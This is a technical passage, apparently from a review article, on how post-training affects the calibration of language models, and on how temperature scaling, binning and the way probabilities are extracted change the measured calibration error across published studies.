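| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.405 | 0.361 |

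The correction helped much less than it does with token probabilities, probably because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any power. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, its share is 1, and no temperature can lower it. Ten samples will also usually give a share of 1 whether the token probability is 0.98 or 0.999, so the difference between the two is lost.

Shares also mislead when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of naming a composite integer from 1 to 100. A model that picks integers at random is right about three quarters of the time, but each number has a share of only 0.01.

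### Why the theory is about a temperature of 1

Next-token training computes its loss from the softmax of the logits as they are, at a temperature of 1. Write $\beta$ for $1/T$ and $z_y$ for the logit of the token that actually came next. The average loss at another temperature would be

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sum_j e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_y\Bigr]$$

and its slope at a temperature of 1 is

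$$L'(1) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y\Bigr]$$

If the slope is positive, the model gives high-logit tokens more probability than their frequency in the real text justifies, so its distribution is too sharp and a higher temperature would lower the loss. Next-token training tends to remove this kind of error, so a well-trained base model should have a slope near zero on its training text, where the best temperature is then about 1.

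The natural temperature for testing a model's own calibration is 1, for base and tuned models alike, because a setting such as 0.7 is chosen after training. A base model that is calibrated at 1 will be overconfident at 0.7 and underconfident at 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues also used a temperature of 1 when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The target for each question was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were right.

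If a deployed product samples at a temperature of 0.7, the share of users who receive a given answer follows the probabilities at 0.7. Measuring those probabilities is a legitimate way to study the deployed system, as long as the result isn't presented as an effect of training.

### One temperature for a tuned model

In temperature scaling, researchers fit $T$ to answers already marked right or wrong, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. On multiple-choice questions, they should apply the temperature to the answer labels alone. Suppose the label B has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. Applying a temperature of 2.5 over the whole vocabulary lowers B to 0.006, because the small gains of the other tokens add up.

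In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF model on three different evaluations with a single temperature of 2.5. Earlier tests of gender bias were consistent with this, since RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't correct.

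The value of 2.5 doesn't carry over to every task. He et al. fitted a separate temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of seven tasks. The temperatures ranged from 1.25 on OpenBookQA to 3.62 on CivilComments, a test of recognizing toxic comments, with 2.27 on MMLU and 3.05 on TruthfulQA. On a four-option question, the OpenBookQA temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.89, while the TruthfulQA temperature lowers it to 0.56.

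He and colleagues wanted a method that needs only five examples per task. Five right-or-wrong marks give a very noisy estimate of accuracy, so they fitted the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's instead:

$$\min_T \sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_T^{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $x_i$ is the prompt for example $i$. The target for each example is now a whole distribution. The method assumes that the base model is calibrated, so the prompt includes the other examples as solved questions, the format in which base models do best.

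They published the ECE for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging over the subjects gives the following:

| Correction for Llama-2-Chat 70B | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | |
| Temperature fitted to five marked answers | 0.150 | 23 |
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | 0.112 | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

The fixed temperature did the most harm in subjects where the tuned model was already fairly well calibrated. In marketing, it raised ECE from 0.065 to 0.178, while the temperature fitted to the base model lowered ECE to 0.038. In professional law, where ECE started at 0.313, both corrections worked well. A single temperature can't suit both subjects if the model's high confidence is mostly justified in one and mostly unjustified in the other.

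### A different temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature vary from token to token. They added one small network layer that computes a temperature for the next token from the model's internal state. All the logits at a position get the same temperature, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change.

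They trained the layer on general instruction data. The loss rewards a higher probability on the model's top token when that token matches the real one, and otherwise pulls the whole distribution toward uniform. If the two parts have equal weight, the ideal probability for the top token is almost exactly the rate at which it is right. Plain cross-entropy, which lacks the pull toward uniform, did worse in their tests.

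| Tuned model | MMLU, no correction | MMLU, one temperature | MMLU, adaptive | TruthfulQA, no correction | TruthfulQA, one temperature | TruthfulQA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The single temperature performs much worse here than in the earlier work, but Xie and colleagues fitted it to the same general instruction data, not to exam questions. Most tokens in ordinary replies are grammar and filler rather than the answer, so a temperature that suits the average token can be far too low for a label. These results favor adaptive scaling when no questions from the target task are available, but they don't contradict the finding that one well-chosen temperature can correct much of the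 error on a given task. The adaptive method also helped little in some cases, lowering Qwen-7B-Chat's ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.272 to 0.254.

### Fitting the temperature without marked answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, also used the base model as the target. They fitted the temperature on questions without labelled answers and found that matching the base model on all of them made the tuned model underconfident.

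Problems arise on questions where the two models choose different answers, because the base model's confidence describes its own choice. Suppose tuning changes 10 percent of the answers, and on those questions the base model is right 20 percent of the time and the tuned model 60 percent. Tuning then raises overall accuracy by 0.04. If the tuned model's average confidence matches that of a calibrated base model, it will be underconfident by 0.04. The disagreements also push the fitted temperature up, because flattening the distribution is often the only way to make the tuned model's top answer less likely.

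Luo and colleagues offer a proof that the best temperature for such a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, but this doesn't always hold with more than two options. For example, if the tuned model puts Canberra barely ahead of Sydney and the base model prefers Sydney to Canberra by 0.8 to 0.2, a moderate temperature fits much better than a flat distribution. Still, in their experiment with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the temperature rose to very high values when they fitted it on disagreements alone.

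To fix this, they use only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. For comparison, they also fit a temperature to marked answers.

| Tuned model | Test | ECE, no correction | ECE, fitted without marks | ECE, fitted with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
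| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

The MMLU results are averages over separate subjects of about 246 questions each. As with the 285-question sample in the template study, chance alone could produce an ECE of roughly 0.06, so the remaining error of about 0.08 may be mostly noise. The lower values on MedMCQA fit this explanation. The method beat marked answers on some MMLU rows partly because the marked sets for each subject were small.

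A tuned model's confidence can be corrected using a base model other than the one it was tuned from. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence on MedMCQA with three small open base models, and ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. Gemma-3-12B, the best calibrated of the three, gave the lowest error.

However, this reasoning has a gap, because agreement between two models is itself evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.60 on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. The tuned model agrees with it on 70 of them, and 50 of those shared answers are right. Accuracy on the shared answers is then 0.71, so the base model's 0.60 is too low a target even though the base model is perfectly calibrated overall. The method's good results may come partly from this error offsetting the tuned model's overconfidence on the questions the method leaves out.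 The correction can also fall well short, as it does for the specialized math model in the last row of the table.

### What a successful correction implies

ECE can be low even when confidence is uninformative, so the Brier score is a better guide to how much useful information a correction has recovered. Without correction, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a Brier score of 0.313 on MMLU and an accuracy of 0.474. Stating a confidence of 0.474 for every answer would have scored 0.249, so the model's confidences were worse than a constant. Adaptive scaling lowered the score to 0.227, which is better than the constant. The useful information was already in the model's probabilities and internal state, but excess confidence had obscured it. On TruthfulQA, however, the corrected score of 0.264 was still worse than the 0.218 that a constant would have scored.

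Luo and colleagues also corrected three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the Allen Institute for AI had released from successive stages of post-training. They tested the models on MedMCQA.

| Training so far | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Supervised tuning and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

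DPO raised the ECE by 0.10, but after correction the three versions have nearly the same Brier score. DPO seems to have sharpened the probabilities without destroying much of the information in them. The last stage hardly changed anything, so this result doesn't settle Kadavath and colleagues' worry about more intensive reinforcement learning, which needs a separate test on models with much longer runs.

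The mathematics of preference training suggests when a temperature will be enough. If training maximizes a reward $r(y)$ minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the base model's distribution $\pi_0$, the best possible tuned distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reward is higher for answers the base model already favors, in proportion to their log-probability, so that $r(y) = a \log \pi_0(y)$. Then

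$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + a/\lambda}$$

This is the base distribution at a lower temperature, and a correction of $T = 1 + a/\lambda$ restores it exactly. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 would correspond to $a/\lambda = 1.5$. A reward for other qualities, such as a reassuring tone, changes the answers' relative probabilities in ways that no single temperature can reverse. The wide range of temperatures in He and colleagues' tests suggests that real training has both kinds of effect.

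Even so, the miscalibration isn't an artifact of measurement. Choosing a better position for reading a label corrects the researcher's measurement of the model, whereas dividing the logits by 2.5 replaces the model's distribution with one that users don't receive. At a temperature of 1, a model with 0.95 on a wrong label gives that label in about 95 of 100 replies, so a user who asks again will probably see the same mistake. Developers can't fix this by generating replies at 2.5 either, because the many unlikely tokens would together be sampled most of the time, as in the example where B fell to 0.006.

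The correction helps only if someone has fitted it and applies it before acting on the confidence. An application that accepts answers above 0.9 would accept the answer at its uncorrected confidence of 0.95, but a temperature of 2.5 would lower that confidence to 0.63, and the application would send the answer to a person.

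## How much of tuned models' miscalibration comes from the extraction

Fitting a temperature can lower a tuned model's calibration error without showing what caused the error. Post-training may have made the model overconfident, or the method used to extract its probabilities may only make it look overconfident. Measuring both the base model and its tuned version with several extraction methods helps distinguish these explanations.

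### A test for artifacts

The measured calibration gap between a base model and its tuned version depends on the full set of extraction choices, from the scored string to the temperature and the binning. If the gap vanishes under a defensible set of choices, the gaps measured for that pair under other sets are artifacts of measurement. If the gap varies but stays positive under every defensible set, post-training harmed calibration, and the extraction choices only change how large the harm looks.

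A defensible extraction reads the probabilities at a temperature of 1, at a point where both models would naturally answer, and renormalizes them over the answer labels. It doesn't use a correction fitted to graded answers, because that would remove most of the calibration gap whatever its cause.

A gap near zero means little if the base model is also badly calibrated. If both models have an ECE of 0.20, the gap is zero, but the extraction probably suits neither. The questions also have to be hard enough that the models get some wrong. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.05 on average, so an easy test will show a small gap even for a model that gives every answer 100 percent confidence.

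### How binning changes the size of the gap

Binning comes last in the measurement, but it can change the size of the gap more than most of the earlier choices. Take a model that is nearly certain of every answer and has accuracy $a$ on questions with $K$ options. If researchers bin only the chosen answers, every answer has a confidence near 1, so

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chosen}} = 1 - a$$

If they bin every option, each question contributes $K$ entries. The chosen option has a confidence near 1 and is right with frequency $a$. The other $K - 1$ options have a confidence near 0. One of them is the correct answer on a fraction $1 - a$ of the questions, so each is right with an average frequency of $(1-a)/(K-1)$. Weighting the two groups by size gives

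$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{K}(1-a) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

Binning every option therefore halves such a model's ECE on four-option questions and cuts it to a fifth on ten-option questions. The Brier score follows the same two formulas, because every error is 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change it.

The halving also holds approximately for less extreme models. If a model's average confidence in its chosen answers is $c$ and it is overconfident throughout, its ECE is $c - a$ over chosen answers and $2(c-a)/K$ over all $K$ options. A model with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70 has an ECE of 0.20 over chosen answers and 0.10 over all four options. The ratio can change when chosen and rejected options fall into the same bin, because their errors partly cancel. On a four-option question, this can happen only at confidences between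 about 0.25 and 0.5, where a very confident model has few answers.

Binning scales the calibration error of both the base model and the tuned model, so it can't create a gap between them where none exists. GPT-4's gap of 0.067 would be roughly 0.13 if measured over the chosen answers.

### Two published figures for the same model

At an accuracy of 0.58 on four options, the formulas give 0.42 and 0.21. Both are close to published ECEs for the tuned Gemma 3 4B on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study of chat templates reports 0.421, and *Mind the Gap*, which studies the space before the label, reports 0.204. The model's accuracy was about 58 percent in both studies.

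The two papers' definitions predict the opposite of their results, which counts against binning, the obvious explanation for the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the higher number, but they describe using the probabilities of all four options, which should give the lower one. *Mind the Gap* reports the lower number with a formula that uses only the predicted label, which should give the higher one.

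For the template study, the mismatch is almost certain, because the model's Brier score is also too high for a calculation over all options.

The case is weaker for *Mind the Gap*, because an ECE of 0.204 over chosen answers is possible if the model's average confidence was no higher than 0.78. But the model's confidence would then have been close to 1 in one study and much lower in the other, even though both used its chat template and read the label after "Answer:" in the assistant's turn. Binning over all options is the more likely explanation, but confirming it would require the code behind the papers.

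Three pairs of base and tuned models appear in both studies. The table reports results with the chat template for the tuned models and, for *Mind the Gap*, with the space joined to the label.

| Model pair | Tuned ECE, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Tuned ECE, *Mind the Gap* | Gap, template study | Half of that gap | Gap, space study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
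| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.204 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.186 |

Halving the template study's three gaps brings each to within 0.02 of the corresponding gap in the other study. Binning probably explains almost all of the difference between their figures for Gemma, 0.360 and 0.186.

Binning doesn't fully explain why the tuned Llama 3.1 8B has a higher ECE in the template study than in the space study, *Mind the Gap*. Half of its ECE in the template study is 0.083, still more than twice the 0.038 in the space study. The template study probably used 285 questions, which gives the accuracy a standard error of about 0.027, or 0.014 after halving, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference of 0.045. The prompts may account for some of it, because *Mind the Gap* used a system message to tell tuned models to give only the answer, in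 a fixed form, and the template study did not.

### Where the gap nearly disappears

Other extraction choices can change a calibration gap's sign as well as its size. Oh and Hwang found that scoring the options' text reversed the gap between base and tuned models for some pairs, and that separating the space from the label hid 0.057 of Gemma 3 4B's gap. Adding the chat template accounted for 17 percent of the average rise in ECE among six pairs. If several such choices favor the base model in the same study, they could plausibly produce most of a modest gap.

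The results for Llama 3.1 8B give the best support for this view. *Mind the Gap* used a fixed opening, the normal tokenization of the label and renormalized probabilities, which together meet most of the conditions above. The table compares the Llama pair with Mistral 7B v0.3 on all six tests in the study.

| Test | Llama base ECE | Llama tuned ECE | Llama gap | Mistral base ECE | Mistral tuned ECE | Mistral gap |
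|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| HellaSwag | 0.026 | 0.019 | −0.007 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.019 | 0.002 | −0.017 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.007 |

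Llama's gap is 0.014 or less on every test except MMLU. ARC-Easy is weak evidence because the tuned model gets more than 90 percent of the questions right, which leaves little room for overconfidence. HellaSwag is much better evidence because the tuned model gets only a little over half of the 10,003 questions right. If it had been nearly certain of its answers, its ECE would have been above 0.20 even when counting all options. Its actual ECE was 0.019, slightly below the base model's.

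The same method gives a positive gap for Mistral on all six tests, so it doesn't always remove the gap. Post-training seems to have harmed Mistral's calibration much more than Llama's.

Asking the models whether a proposed answer is true gives a similar split between families. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU, moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn lowered the calibration gap by very different amounts among the six pairs:

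| Model pair | Base ECE | Gap, answer in assistant's turn | Gap, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.042 | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.086 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.634 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.275 | 0.149 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn removed the gap for both Llama models. The 8B result means little, because its base model was badly calibrated on this task. The 70B result is clearer, with an ECE of 0.027 for the base model and 0.022 for the tuned one. The gap remained large for both Gemma models.

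Judging a user's answer is a different task from choosing one, so the gap's disappearance for Llama 70B doesn't prove that the model's probabilities over A to D are calibrated. Still, the model retained the information needed for calibrated judgments after post-training. An extraction artifact plausibly explains much of the miscalibration reported for Llama 3.1, but it is a poor explanation for Gemma 3's.

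### Training that changes only the format

The opposite approach is to keep the extraction fixed and vary the training. He and colleagues did this with the original Llama 7B base model, using a simple artificial task of choosing which of four options matched a word named in the question. The base model got about 70 percent of these right, so training could still improve it. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those.

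Their experiment had six versions, three with supervised training and three with DPO. For each method, the training targeted the format of the reply, the choice of answer, or both. In terms of the Australia question, the DPO pairs would look like this:

| Version | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | (B) | It's (B) |
| Choice only | (B) | (A) |
| Both | (B) | It's (A) |

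The supervised versions worked similarly. They computed the loss on the opening parenthesis, on the letter, or on both.

He et al. then tested the models on MMLU, which is unrelated to the artificial task. Training on format alone made the model more likely to start with a parenthesis, but its accuracy, confidence and ECE stayed close to those of the base model with solved examples. All four versions trained on the choice of answer became overconfident, and choice-only DPO had the worst effect.

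This is strong evidence that the overconfidence is not purely an artifact of extraction, because the researchers read the probabilities the same way throughout. If learning an answer format were enough to cause it, the format-only versions would have been overconfident too.

The theory about cross-entropy covers only questions like those in the training data, so overconfidence on MMLU after supervised training on choices doesn't contradict it. The artificial training questions always have a clear right answer, so near-certainty is justified once a model has learned the task. That high confidence probably carried over to MMLU, where the model lacked the knowledge to support it.

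The experiment used one small model from 2023 and a very narrow task. He et al. regard the format-only training as a proof of concept, because nobody knows how to separate format from choice in ordinary open-ended training data.

They also followed two real models through post-training. One started from the original Llama 7B, and its confidence on MMLU rose during supervised tuning and again during reinforcement learning. The other, Zephyr, started from Mistral 7B. Its confidence stayed the same during supervised tuning and jumped during DPO. The supervised version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

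The probability of the opening parenthesis changed by varying amounts during these stages, but confidence in the chosen answer never fell, so changes in format can't easily explain the pattern. The jump also came without much new knowledge, since the preference data contained little of what MMLU tests.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Every result so far depends on labels or on a token such as "true". Nakkiran and colleagues avoided both by sampling complete replies and grouping them by meaning, so "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" count as the same answer.

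Formally, a function $B$ assigns each reply $z$ to a question $x$ to one of a finite number of groups. The probability of group $k$ is the total over all the replies in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its largest group, and its answer is correct if that group matches the reference answer. For a calibrated model, the largest group should be right on 70 percent of the questions with a confidence of 0.70. This confidence is a sum of probabilities over different wordings, so computing it requires neither length normalization nor a choice of reading position.

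Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 50 samples per question at temperature 1. They tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. Every prompt included five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for math, step-by-step reasoning.

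The work produced more than 650 measurements. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration hardly depended on size, and even models with 1 billion parameters or fewer did well. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

The clearest comparison by type of training again involved Mistral 7B and its Zephyr descendants. On freely worded replies, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised version did better. He et al. had found the same pattern in this lineage using the probabilities of answer letters on MMLU. Neither an accident of label tokens nor an error in grouping the freely worded replies could explain both results, because each could affect only one of the two methods.

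Grouping by meaning still involves extraction choices. A tuned Qwen model extracted and grouped the non-math answers, so its mistakes affect the measured confidence. The tuned models got explicit formatting instructions as well as solved examples. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the researchers discarded such replies to the math questions.

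Using the most common answer's share as the confidence still biases it upward, though less with 50 samples than with ten. The bias mostly affects models that spread their answers widely. Base models generally do this more than overconfident tuned models, so the bias probably works against the finding.

### Why reasoning complicates the comparison

Base models lost their calibration on math when they reasoned step by step. They became underconfident because their most common final answer was nearly always right but appeared in a much smaller share of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The gap between tuned and base models after reasoning can therefore be small because the base model is also miscalibrated, so the artifact test has to check the base model's error.

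Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this from their theory. Training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give that answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of Australia, but not when asked for the result of a long calculation.

One test of this idea used five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. For each model and reply style, a small LoRA adapter was trained to output the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Calibration error was low where the adapter learned this distribution well, and high for step-by-step reasoning, where it learned the distribution poorly. This supports the proposed mechanism, but a correlation across 15 combinations of model and reply style, all from one model family, can't establish it.

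### Probability collapsing onto one label

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) studied labels again, using newer models and a careful extraction. It tested up to 20 open models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

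They wrote four prompts, each with three solved examples, and compared the label mass each one produced. The prompt they used for the main results worked best across model types. They then used constrained decoding to limit the answer to a valid label. These steps make it unlikely that an unfamiliar format or a low label mass caused the results.

Instruction tuning raised ECE in most of the model families. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one label for almost every question, which Müller and colleagues call polarization. For a fully polarized model, the ECE over chosen answers is $1 - a$, as derived above. ECE was also higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. For polarized models, the difference may mostly reflect lower accuracy, because their confidence is close to 1 on every test.

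Extraction can also determine which models researchers can compare. Müller and colleagues had to leave out the Gemma 3 27B base model because its 20 most likely tokens included no labels. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 73 percent accuracy for the same model by reading its label probabilities after a different prompt.

Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception to the polarization. This doesn't hold for every Mistral model, since the older Mistral 7B v0.3 had a positive gap on all six tests in *Mind the Gap*. The models in the newer benchmark came out between July 2024 and June 2025 and may have been post-trained differently.

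Results for reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their label probabilities concentrated on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at length, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. The calibration of these two was about as good as that of the base models or better.

Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training pipelines, but they couldn't test this because the providers haven't disclosed their pipelines. The contrast between Mistral's instruction-tuned models and Magistral suggests that the particular training matters more than the provider.

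The results for reasoning models are also weaker evidence that training damages calibration, because probabilities read after long reasoning are often near 1 anyway, as Ma and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B. So the spread-out probabilities of the larger Qwen3 model are more surprising than the collapse in gpt-oss. The difference may come from the tasks or from how the models end their reasoning.

### Can sampling remove the gap?

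A separate experiment by Müller and colleagues seems to support the artifact view. They sampled ten long replies per prompt from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models and used agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. They describe this measure as well calibrated, even for models whose token probabilities had collapsed. If so, tuned models may be calibrated when researchers measure confidence by sampling answers.

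The experiment can't measure the calibration gap between base and tuned models because it left out base models, which couldn't perform the long-form tasks well enough. Its main comparison of methods also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can miss constant overconfidence. For example, if the bins have confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and accuracy is 0.20 lower in each one, the correlation is 1 even though the ECE is 0.20.

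The multiple-choice task also differed, because the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect instead of choosing among the four. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who also sampled answers but found many tuned models miscalibrated. Repeating their test with matched base models and reporting the ECE of each model would show how much of the gap sampling removes.

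### Existence, size and ranking

There is strong evidence that post-training can damage calibration. He et al. produced overconfidence by changing only what the training rewarded. Zephyr's DPO stage also produced overconfidence, whether researchers measured confidence from label probabilities or from grouped free-form replies. Newer models give polarized probabilities even under a prompt chosen for high label mass, which makes it even less likely that format alone explains the miscalibration.

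Tuning does not always damage calibration. Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no damage on several tests, and supervised tuning left Mistral 7B's calibration largely intact. Claims that tuned models are miscalibrated should therefore specify the kind of training. The newest models in the benchmark by Müller and colleagues date from August 2025, so these results may not apply to models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

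How much tuning harms calibration is far less certain. Gemma 3 4B's gap on MMLU is 0.360 or 0.186, probably depending on the binning. Llama 3.1 8B's gap ranges from 0.033 to 0.100 on MMLU and falls slightly below zero on HellaSwag. One or two extraction choices could account for all of a gap of 0.05 or less, but not all of a gap of 0.30, although they still affect its exact value.

Ranking models by ECE is even less reliable, because an overconfident model's error depends heavily on its accuracy $a$. Dividing the ECE over chosen answers by $1 - a$ shows how close each model is to being always certain. The table gives this ratio for the tuned models in the template study, assuming the study computed ECE over chosen answers.

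| Tuned model, with template | Accuracy | ECE | ECE divided by (1 − accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.1% | 0.421 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.53 |

Qwen3 30B has a lower ECE than Llama 3.1 8B mainly because it gets more questions right. Its overconfidence is 82 percent of the maximum possible at its accuracy, compared with 54 percent for Llama. The last column also separates the models by family much more clearly than ECE does, which fits the idea that the post-training recipe matters more than model size. With so few questions, though, small differences in this column mean little.

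A chat model's confidence can be miscalibrated and still help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) reports this result from tests of 15 chat models. For example, a model can be far too confident overall but still assign 0.9999 to the answers it usually gets right and 0.99 to those it often gets wrong.

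Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration can't restore information once the scores have fully collapsed. This is true if the confidences are identical, but scores that only look identical on a reliability diagram may still be in a useful order. AUROC can distinguish these cases if researchers compute it from unrounded log-probabilities.
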